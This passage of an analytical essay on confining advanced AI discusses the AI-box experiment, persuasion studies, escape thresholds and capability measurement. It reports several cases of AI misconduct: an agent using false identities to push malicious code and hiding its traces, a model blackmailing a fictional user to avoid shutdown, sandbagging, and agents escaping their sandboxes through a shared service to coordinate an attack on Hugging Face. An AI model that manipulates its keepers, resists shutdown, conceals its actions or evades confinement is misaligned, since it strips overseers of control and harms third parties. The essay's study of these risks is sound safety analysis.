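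The most common objection is to the secrecy. The rules forbid both players to reveal anything except the outcome, and the wiki article *AI-box experiment* criticizes this as contrary to the methods of science. Yudkowsky wanted to stop readers from looking at a transcript and deciding that they would have held out. One reader reacted this way when pinkgothic (2015) described a winning game in detail in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, commenting that he would never have done what the gatekeeper did.

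Secrecy also hides why the gatekeeper let the AI out. A player who worries about AI might do so to make other people take the danger seriously, but a real keeper would have no such motive. Yudkowsky's rules forbid appeals to the real world, and he says he followed them in the first two games, but outsiders can't check. His accounts of the stakes don't fully agree. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes the $20 game as a bet in which the other player risked $20 and he risked nothing, but according to his 2002 page, he was the one who would have to pay if he lost. The discrepancy hardly matters to the result, but readers have little evidence besides such recollections.

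The players also chose to take part. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who wanted to box a superhuman AI and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. Their confidence makes his early wins more impressive. But these players enjoyed arguing about AI and were ready to take a strange argument seriously, and a laboratory could choose operators with neither trait.

Having a human play the AI makes release less likely in some ways and more likely in others. A superintelligence should be much more persuasive than Yudkowsky, would have more than two hours, and could offer real benefits that would make it harder to refuse. But his gatekeepers had very little to lose by giving in, while a real keeper might believe that opening the box could kill everyone.

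Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they undermine the argument that if people can't think of anything that would persuade them, nothing would. As he puts it, their brains have searched for a path and not yet found one. At least two people who were confident in 2002 that they couldn't be persuaded were wrong. The games don't show how often trained keepers would give in, or whether any would hold out against a superintelligence.

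### Persuasion in experiments

Researchers have since used much larger samples to measure how persuasive AI models are. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. They published the plan for each experiment before collecting the data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, supported the work.

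In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how much further each group of human persuaders moved people than the control conversation did, and how much further the AI moved people than each human group did.

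| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The laypeople were selected through a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In their coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. No layperson or debater had a higher estimated effect than the AI. The best individual moved people by 9.9 points, compared with the AI's 13.9 in the same two experiments.

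The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell when a partner was making things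 up.

As a practical precaution against manipulation, operators can limit how much and how fast a confined system writes. This would make the system less useful to people who want long answers, and although it would also be less persuasive, it would still be as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

### From a changed opinion to a broken rule

For a keeper, releasing a system is very different from moving a slider to rate agreement with a proposal. Someone whose rating rises from 20 to 34 out of 100 has been persuaded in the sense the experiments measure, but still disagrees with the proposal and would presumably still refuse to act on it. Some people moved much further. Of those who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. But they had not committed to staying opposed, and changing their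 answer had no consequences for them.

The donation experiment used real money, but participants could give at most £1, which they had just received, and donating it broke no rule. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which an AI's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on behaviour. Conversations full of information were the most effective at changing opinions but less effective at getting people to take political action. The results on opinions are therefore not enough to predict what a keeper would do.

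In one respect the participants were easier to persuade than keepers would be, because they did not know that they might be talking to an AI with a motive to deceive them. That may matter less than it seems, since according to Hackenburg and colleagues, telling people that an AI wrote a message has not been found to make it less persuasive. But telling people that an AI wrote a message is a much weaker warning than telling them that the AI is trying to escape.

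A real keeper might also be easier to persuade because they might work with the same system every day for a year, whereas the participants talked to strangers for a quarter of an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages can be unusually effective within an existing relationship. They did not test whether people come to trust an AI in this way or whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

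The effects of single conversations mostly wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI's nor the humans' effect on donations was detectable. This fading offers little protection if a keeper can open the box immediately, because a system has to persuade that person only once. It suggests making keepers wait before they act on a decision to release, but the follow-up doesn't show how much persuasion wears off in a day or a week, so nobody knows how long the wait should be.

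### An AI agent and a software maintainer

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get a real person to let something through a barrier he was guarding. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times using several models. The institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

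In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. The project's maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent researched the people who ran the project, created several false identities and used them to press him to accept it, but he refused. SC Media (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir had warned the maintainer that the code contained malware, and that the agent then used a false account to discredit Demir. The agent also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

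The episode supports the argument from manipulation by suggesting that a confined system might manipulate its keepers without wanting to leave, if opening the box would help with a task they had given it. Nobody had asked the agent to deceive anyone, and nothing suggests that it wanted freedom. AISI thinks it was trying to complete the challenge and kept looking for ways to do so.

It is harder to say whether the agent understood what it was doing. In its first report, AISI said the agent might have believed it was in a fictional scenario. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, describes an October follow-up by AISI and Anthropic. Mythos 5 often continued even after being told its target was a real person unrelated to the test, although in its reasoning it frequently treated real targets as simulated. When Anthropic replayed the run from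 one point in the transcript, the model began the attack in 83 percent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. The 83 percent figure applies only to situations that had already reached that point. In the original test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs.

The maintainer was more like a gatekeeper than the people in the persuasion experiments were. He could let something in, had a duty to check it first, and faced an opponent trying to get a particular decision from him. His refusal shows that a present-day model can fail to persuade someone in that position even when it uses false identities. But this is only one case, and AISI warns that in several others the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

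Manipulation can also take the form of threats. In 2025 Anthropic gave several models access to the emails of a fictional user who was having an affair and planned to shut the models down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* points out that the researchers set out to produce blackmail and tried repeatedly to get it. The test therefore doesn't measure how often a model would make such threats unprompted. It does illustrate why operators should keep their personal information away from a confined system, since it can't threaten to reveal something it doesn't know.

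### What keepers could do

Several gatekeepers are safer than one only if none of them can open the box alone. Suppose each of three gatekeepers has a 10 percent chance of giving in at some point, independently of the others. The chance that the system gets out is 0.1 percent if all three must agree to release it, but 27 percent if any one of them can. In 2002, Yudkowsky suggested testing both arrangements but did not run the tests himself.

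The keepers' chances of being persuaded are unlikely to be independent. If the same argument works on everyone, three keepers are no better than one, and the risk is 10 percent again. A system could also win over one keeper and leave that person to persuade the others, who would trust a colleague more than a machine. The agent in the AISI test tried to separate the maintainer from the person warning him. It would help if some keepers never read the system's messages and approved a release only when it met conditions written in advance, because the system would then have to influence them through somebody else.

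A more direct answer is to remove the power to release the system, which targets the first premise. A laboratory could keep the machine off any network and give nobody the authority to connect it, but someone would usually still be physically able to do so. Yudkowsky notes that an AI might escape from a badly secured building by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone. Guards and locked rooms reduce the number of people who could connect the system, and a laboratory can also keep those who remain from talking to it. This approach suits permanent confinement much better than confinement for testing.

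A keeper can also decide beforehand not to release the system, whatever it says. In the discussion under *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, one reader proposes answering every offer with some version of "that may well be so, but I won't let you out". The reader says that doing this properly amounts to being bored for two hours. This probably works well in the game, but Yudkowsky's first gatekeepers let him out even though he had told them they could resolve to believe whatever they liked, as strongly as they liked. Someone who works with the system for years also has to keep the resolution when a relative is dying and the system says it has a cure. A rule that other people enforce is safer than one that depends on the keeper's own will, for the same reason that banks fit vaults with time locks.

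Persuasion may also have a ceiling, beyond which extra intelligence makes little difference. The experiments offer a little support for this. The debating champions moved people only about a point further than the selected laypeople, and coaching produced no clear improvement. For the AI, going from about 12 claims per conversation to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. If that rate continued, an AI would need around 1,500 claims to double its measured effect. That is almost two claims a second for 15 minutes, which is faster than anyone could read.

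That calculation limits only one method of persuasion. A superintelligence could choose far more convincing claims, or rely on trust, flattery or fear. Nobody has measured how effective those methods could be, but con artists and spies have already talked trained people into breaking rules. Even if persuasion has a limit, it is too high to protect every operator, though it might protect a few who were carefully chosen and could not act alone.

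## The claim that a weak system needs no box and a strong one escapes it

A few carefully chosen operators might hold out against a moderately persuasive system and still give in to a superintelligence. Some critics conclude that a box is useless against either, because the weaker system would do little harm outside it and the superintelligence would get out anyway. If they are right, confinement is futile at every level of ability, however well engineers build the box.

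### Three thresholds and a window

The claim depends on the order of three levels of capability:

- D is the level at which an unconfined system becomes dangerous.
- E is the level at which a system can get out of a given box.
- U is the level at which a system can do the work its owners want from it.

Let D be the level of capability at which an unconfined system becomes dangerous, and E the level at which a system can escape its box. The critics are right only if E is at or below D. Suppose D is 50 on some scale and E is 40. A system that scores 45 can escape but does no great harm, and one that scores 60 escapes and does great harm. If E is 80 instead, the box holds the system that scores 60. The range from D up to E is the window in which a system is dangerous unconfined but can't yet escape.

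Suppose there is a range of capability in which a system is dangerous enough to need a box but too weak to escape it. Whether the owners profit from that range depends on how capable a system must be to do the work they want. If the work requires less capability than escaping does, a system can do it inside the box. If it requires more, any system able to do the work can also escape, though the owners can still study weaker systems in the box.

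E depends on the box. The same program can escape more easily from a laptop with a wireless card than from a machine in a locked room with no network. To show that confinement is futile in general, a critic has to show that E is at or below D for every box that people could build. The breakouts of 2026 are evidence only about the boxes involved.

The thresholds also treat capability as one number, although real systems are good at some things and bad at others. Without that assumption, the claim is that every system that would be dangerous outside the box can get out of it. A single counterexample would refute this, such as a program that could disable hospital computers over the internet but couldn't get off a machine with no connection.

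### Whether danger and escape arrive together

The best reason to think that D and E coincide is that they depend on the same skills. A system that can break into a bank can also look for flaws in the software that isolates it, and one that can talk strangers out of their savings can try to manipulate its operators. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin*, on the MIRI website, that methods for solving the problems we set readily carry over to problems we don't want solved, just as nobody can build a system that is able to drive red cars but not blue ones.

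He also lists examples of a dangerous level of intelligence, and several include getting out. In one, a system gains unauthorised access to the internet and pays a person to put together a nanosystem, a molecular-scale machine. In another, a system gains access and builds something smarter than itself on hacked computers. The list is reasonable for its purpose, which is to show when a first mistake could be fatal. But D concerns a system that is already free. It would have to design the nanosystem and pay the person, but it wouldn't have to break out first. A system that can do the rest of the plan but not the breakout is in the window.

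A free system can also choose its targets, so it needs much less skill at fraud or hacking than a confined one. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would comply with some fraudulent request. A system that writes to a million people will find about a hundred who do. A confined system that can ask only three operators, no more gullible than average, has a 0.03 percent chance of success. Similarly, a free system can search millions of computers for the worst defended, while a confined one faces a few programs that its keepers chose and hardened.

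Escaping also adds steps to any harmful plan. If a plan has five steps and the system has a 90 percent chance of completing each, the plan works 59 percent of the time. If escaping first takes five more steps of the same difficulty, the figure falls to 35 percent.

The risk of being caught probably matters more. Suppose each escape attempt has a 5 percent chance of working. A system that can try 50 times unnoticed has a 92 percent chance of escaping. If the keepers notice half of the failed attempts and shut the system down when they do, its chance falls to about 10 percent. If they notice only one failure in ten, its chance is about a third. So a box with weak walls can still be worth having if somebody watches it and shuts the system down when they see an attempt.

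Watching for failed escape attempts works least well against a patient system. Yudkowsky expects an AI to seriously consider defeating its creators only once it fully expects to win, so such a system would make no failed attempts for anyone to notice. Even when an attempt does fail, keepers under pressure to finish a project may repair the hole and carry on, which gives the system another try.

These considerations suggest that D is below E for a carefully built and well-watched box, at least while systems are near human ability, but they don't show how wide the gap is. For a careless box, E may well be lower than D. A box protects only against what a system does outside it, so a system that can't get out may still do harm through answers its owners can't check.

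### Prisons and a chess handicap

Sceptics of the futility arguments sometimes point to prisons. Some prisoners are cleverer than any of their guards, and prisoners usually outnumber guards, but most stay inside, in large part because of walls, which have no intelligence.

The comparison with prisons does show that being cleverer than the guards isn't enough to escape. But even the cleverest prisoner is only somewhat cleverer than the guards, whereas a superintelligence would be far cleverer than its keepers. People have also improved prisons over centuries by learning from escapes, which a society can survive because one escaped prisoner seldom threatens everybody. It would be fairer to compare the first box for a superintelligence with the first prison ever built. Guards also don't ask prisoners to design machines that no guard understands, as people might ask a superintelligence to do.

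Prisons are better evidence about systems of roughly human ability. An escaped program at that level could be far more dangerous than an escaped prisoner, because it might run thousands of copies of itself on other people's computers. D, the level at which a system becomes dangerous enough to need a box, is therefore at or below human level. The record of prisons suggests that a good box can hold a system a little above human level. This is a modest argument for a window in which a box is both needed and effective, and it doesn't apply to systems far beyond us.

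A box works more like a chess handicap. A strong chess program can beat many amateurs without its queen, but if it also gives up both rooks, the same amateurs usually win. The program is as clever as before, but it usually has too few pieces left to win. Likewise, keepers can raise E without making the system weaker, by removing its network connection, its memory of earlier sessions or its long conversations with staff.

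In chess, though, both players know every piece on the board and every legal move. Keepers have no such list for a real computer, as the evolved radio showed, so they can't be sure they have removed the system's most powerful means of escape. The amateur can also lose a few games to find the right handicap, whereas keepers might not get another chance after losing once to a superintelligence. Removing abilities such as memory or conversation also makes the system less useful to its owners.

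### The work that matters

Yudkowsky grants that boxing can work on "relatively weak AGIs", but he argues that weak systems can't do the work that matters. His argument therefore doesn't require systems to become dangerous at the same level of capability at which they can escape.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a system must be strong enough to perform a pivotal act, meaning one that stops every rival project. In *AGI Ruin*, on the MIRI website, he estimates that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He compares a modest system kept safely in a box to a sponge, which is very safe but would do nothing to stop those five.

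His example of the power required is a system that could destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and he calls it a mild overestimate of what is needed. Nobody has named a task that a system too weak to be dangerous could do and that would still stop everyone else for a year. He believes no such task exists, and he asks why people would have to wait for AI to do it if it did.

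This argument places U above D, because a system able to do a pivotal act is dangerous. But boxing is futile only if U is also above E. If U were between D and E, a system could be strong enough for a pivotal act, and dangerous, while its box still held. To close this gap, Yudkowsky separately claims that operators are not secure and that nobody can check a pivotal plan before carrying it out. If those claims are false for some kinds of work, a pivotal act might be possible from inside a box.

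The definition of the work is also open to dispute. U is much lower for proving a theorem or designing a better battery than for stopping every rival. Yudkowsky can reply that better batteries won't prevent a disaster at another laboratory. That is true, but a government or a treaty might, and then the box only has to make one laboratory's own system safe. He thinks a worldwide halt to progress would be hard to achieve and that anything less would only delay the danger. So the argument that U is higher than E depends partly on a prediction about politics.

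### What keepers could learn in the window

Another reason Chalmers gives for keeping early systems in the box is that people can examine them before anyone builds the next generation. He suggests giving the first AI and AI+ systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study each generation and decide whether to go on. He calls this a "cautious intelligence explosion" and admits it is very far from foolproof. He tentatively suggests that the time to decide is when the systems begin to design systems as intelligent as themselves.

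U is low for this purpose because the system only has to behave in ways that people can learn from. Yudkowsky agrees that developers can gather all sorts of information from systems too weak to kill anyone, but he doubts whether it will still apply later. In *AGI Ruin*, on the MIRI website, he argues that many problems won't appear naturally at safe levels of capability. His example is a system that deliberately looks more aligned than it is to fool its makers. If that problem is about average in how early it appears, he reasons, around half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear after it.

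Some behaviors may be impossible to observe in a box. A system with no realistic way to overpower its keepers can't show what it would do if it had one. Researchers can stage the situation, as Anthropic did with fictional emails, but a system that recognizes that it is staged may behave differently when the opportunity is real.

Yudkowsky allows that developers could make some problems appear early, in a laboratory, if they correctly predicted which ones to look for and found solutions that carried over to stronger systems. He calls this "possibly kinda hard". That is a serious objection to relying on the window alone, but not a reason to skip it, because systems inside the window are more like a superintelligence than weaker systems are, and nobody could safely study them without a box.

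### Whether the system wants to leave

A strong system escapes only if it tries to. The usual reason to expect it to try is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. Whether a system's goal is to make paperclips or prove theorems, more computers and fewer interruptions will help, and both are easier to get outside the box.

This is most convincing for open-ended goals. A system whose only goal is to answer the current question and then stop gains little from escaping. Chalmers considers a similar kind of AI, which would answer questions or carry out tasks but have no goals of its own. It might pose fewer risks under a responsible controller, and he sees a case for building it first. But he expects the arrangement to be unstable, because somebody will eventually build systems with minds more like ours, if only by copying human brains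 in software.

Chalmers also considers whether the dangerous range might have an upper limit. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right and intelligence brings rationality with it, a superintelligence might be benign and need no box, and only less intelligent systems would be dangerous. David Hume, however, held that a being can be perfectly rational and want anything at all. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain.

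The claim that a strong system escapes its box assumes that the system will try. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that a strong system might escape, which is reason to worry but doesn't make confinement futile. The people confining a system still have to plan for an attempt, because it might try to leave if only to finish a task they gave it.

### Whether keepers can tell where a system stands

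To use a window, keepers have to know when a system is in it. If they wrongly place a system below D, they release something dangerous, and if they wrongly place it below E, they run it in a box that can't hold it. Both mistakes come from underestimating the system. In item 31 of *AGI Ruin*, on the MIRI website, Yudkowsky argues that a strategically aware AI can make people underestimate it. It can choose what they see, so they can't rely on its behaviour to learn anything it wants to hide, including how smart it is.

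A test is therefore much better at showing that a system has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that fails may lack the ability, or it may be failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had an AI review GPT-5's reasoning before OpenAI released the model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and it also found many cases of cheating. METR added that extending the method to more capable models would take considerable work. The method relies on a model writing down what it is really doing, which a model better at deception might not do.

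Hiding an ability is itself an ability, so it too must first appear at some level of capability. Yudkowsky expects such deliberate deception at the level of superintelligence. If it appears only above E, test results would be accurate throughout the window, where keepers need to rely on them. But recent models can already recognise some tests. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of when people are evaluating them and current auditing methods to become less effective.

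Measuring a system's ability is getting harder, even if the system is perfectly honest. A test can put an upper limit on ability only if the system fails part of it, and the tasks that models still fail are long and expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Two specialists have to attempt each task to establish how long people need, which comes to 3,200 hours of work and easily more than a million dollars.

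### How long the window lasts

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a free system becomes dangerous at a horizon of 40 hours and can get out of a certain box at 320 hours. E is then eight times D, and because 8 = 2<sup>3</sup>, three doublings close the window. In general, it lasts

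T × log<sub>2</sub>(E/D)

where T is the doubling time. With a doubling time of four months the window lasts 12 months, and with seven months it lasts 21.

The seven-month and four-month doubling times both come from METR's data. *METR Time Horizons* gives seven months as METR's old estimate and puts more recent growth at about tenfold a year. At that rate, one doubling takes 3.6 months and the window would close in 11 months. The same analysis forecast that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027. The four-month figure comes from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

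The doubling time seems to be the more reliable part of the calculation. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, which would change the length of a 12-month window by at most about five weeks. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to almost five months of growth at a four-month doubling time. So keepers might have a fair idea of how long the window lasts without knowing whether it has opened.

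The pace may also change while the window is open. METR spent part of 2026 inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, and that before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR attributes roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. If a four-month doubling time shortened by the same factor, the window would shrink from 12 months to six, or to between about four and nine across METR's range.

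Careful keepers would use even less of it. If they stop at half of E to allow for measurement error, they give up one of the three doublings.

All of these figures are for how long the most advanced systems take to cross the window. A particular model doesn't cross it unless somebody improves it or gives it better tools. Keepers who stop at a horizon of 100 hours can study that model for ten years, although competitors may pass them within months. Better boxes also extend the window. Suppose security improvements double E every 12 months while capability doubles every four. Each month, capability gains a quarter of a doubling and E gains a twelfth, so the gap narrows by a sixth of a doubling. A gap of three doublings then takes 18 months to close.

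### Why task length is an imperfect stand-in

Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. But success also varied with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing some of the code that runs finished models. Escaping and doing harm are not average tasks, so a time horizon averaged across tasks may misplace the thresholds for both.

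METR's latest results are uneven in the same way. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks to the suite. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where training is easier because a computer can check the answers. A computer can't check persuasion of an operator in the same way, so training for it is harder. A system might be able to break out through software long before it can talk its way out, or the reverse, and E is the lower of those two capability levels.

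The benchmarks may also overstate agents' abilities. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares them with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google and finds that real tasks are messier and the horizons much shorter. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If escape is more like messy work than a benchmark, the window would open later and might last longer.

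A 50 percent success rate is also an odd standard for danger. Keepers would hardly accept a system with a 10 percent chance of escaping, so for them E is well below the level at which a system escapes on half its attempts. D falls for the same reason, and nobody knows which falls further.

A deeper objection is that "eight times" may mean nothing. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same improvement. A small rise in a benchmark score could reflect a huge gain in what a system can do, or almost none. Benchmarks can still rank systems roughly, which is enough to ask whether E is above D, but not to work out a window's length from their ratio. That would require predicting when systems will cross each threshold.

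### A proposal to limit how far systems exceed people

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a policy that depends on locating such thresholds. Pachocki published the company's measurements of perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. He proposed common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to monitor AI reached some concrete milestone, such as a successor to the present practice of reading a model's written reasoning. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*.

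Their proposal would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would also have to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold. The limits would apply even to well-behaved systems because, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains the reasoning, a perfectly aligned system could still slip beyond human control. For the first threshold, the test would be whether people can still monitor what models do.

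This policy would have a similar effect to keeping every system below E until somebody has raised E, though it isn't specifically about boxes. It would also answer part of Yudkowsky's argument from competition, since the limit would bind rivals too. It doesn't require a window between D and E. If E were at or below D, developers could still agree to stop short of D, though they would have to give up any work that needs a more capable system. The policy does require people to find the thresholds before they cross them, and OpenAI's own figures on this are discouraging.

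| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's test data | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4, which could reason productively in writing |
| below 0.8 | major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | further abilities, of an unknown kind |

If these figures are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.5 to 2.1 between GPT-4 and the model that solved open problems. Pachocki stresses that it wasn't obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Yudkowsky's response that nobody on Earth predicted the levels at which they would appear. Perplexity also measures only the first stage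 of training. Thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph despite almost three years of progress between them, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress. Altman and Brockman would use perplexity together with other evaluations.

The proposal also lacks a way to enforce it. Constantin notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that it doesn't specify where to set the first limit, who would check that developers comply, or what would happen to those that don't. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), neither the post in which Pachocki published his version nor TechCrunch's report on it mentioned any other developer agreeing.

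Anthropic announced its own delays on the same day as Altman and Brockman's post. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. At a four-month doubling time, six weeks is about a third of a doubling and 14 days about a ninth.

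## How present-day models are connected, and how some broke out of isolation

Chalmers proposes that developers create a system inside a virtual world, tell it nothing about people, and connect it to our world in stages. AI companies now do almost the opposite, training models on human writing and then selling them with access to the internet and customers' files. They still isolate models for some training and testing, but in 2026 several models got out of those environments or found that nobody had closed them properly.

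### What a model knows before anyone confines it

A large language model learns by predicting text, most of it written by people, including novels, textbooks, software and forum arguments. This breaks Chalmers's second condition, that nothing about us should leak in, in the first stage of training, before there is a capable system to confine. Confining the model afterwards can't remove the information.

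Several defences of boxing rely on the system's ignorance, so they don't apply to a system built this way. titotal doubts how much a mind could infer from a few pictures, but that offers little reassurance about a system that has learned from a vast amount of writing on psychology, fraud and computer security, very likely including the literature on boxing. A successor of today's models would have material for persuading people from the start. Public text contains much less about the particular keepers on duty, such as who is in debt or has a sick child, and they can still keep that information from the system.

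Developers could also leave some things out of the training text, such as their own security procedures and papers describing their tests. A system would then lack some useful details, but it could still learn about human psychology from almost any novel. Leaving out human writing altogether, as the designers of a simbox might, would mean giving up the method that produced today's models.

### The argument that developers won't use a box

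In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers won't keep an AI in a box, mostly for commercial reasons. An assistant that can read email and use the web earns more money than one that can't, so they expect companies to give their models all the access they can. Microsoft and Apple already bundle AI that sees a customer's messages, photos and calendar. Companies also let models run code, and their limits on what that code can do often fail. The supplement cites a 2024 paper that found 20 vulnerabilities, 19 of which let an attacker run code remotely, in 11 software frameworks that connect language models to other programs.

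Access on this scale produces far more interactions than people can monitor. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a company that held back wouldn't solve the problem, because an AI built by somebody more reckless would take control of the future instead.

Even people who work on safety connect AI systems to their own accounts. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence safety lab, gave an AI agent called OpenClaw access to her email and watched it rapidly delete her inbox. (An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools.) Yue had given the agent this access herself, so it didn't break out of isolation.

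A high danger rating doesn't necessarily lead to confinement. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reviews OpenAI's safety document for two models that the company released even though both meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. One of them is also the first model OpenAI has deployed externally that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI responded to the ratings with what it described as its strongest safeguards yet, but it chose to restrict how people use the models rather than confine them.

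The argument is a prediction about incentives, which can change. Hindustan Times relays reports that several US banks are restricting what their own agents can access. It also describes a September declaration by the leaders of Finland and Norway, who want systems that fail safety and control tests legally barred from the market. If customers or courts made access expensive enough, isolation might become profitable. On permanent confinement, though, the evidence so far mostly supports Yudkowsky and Soares.

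Their argument is weaker against a box used for testing. Developers do isolate models for this purpose, and the supplement concedes that they don't give AIs internet access during training. That is no longer always true. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, published in August 2026, describes a training experiment in May that had internet access under central controls. Other runs could fetch software from an internal service. OpenAI explains that some work needed browsing or software packages and that its controls balanced security against utility. This is a small-scale version of Chalmers's dilemma, because an environment with no connections would have been safer, but agents couldn't have done some of the work in it.

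### The breakout that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to the public, and the other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. OpenAI ran both as agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym and switched off the usual safeguards against cyber misuse so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet connection, but all the sandboxes shared the internal service that supplied software packages.

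Many of the tasks were probably impossible, though nobody intended this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other. Stuck agents began to look for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave each other messages in the shared service.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

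The message board was what Lampson called a storage channel. It also had receivers, which a single confined system would find hard to arrange. Most of them were copies of the same research model, stuck on similar tasks and searching the same service. Any plan to compare the answers of several supposedly independent AIs has to account for this precedent.

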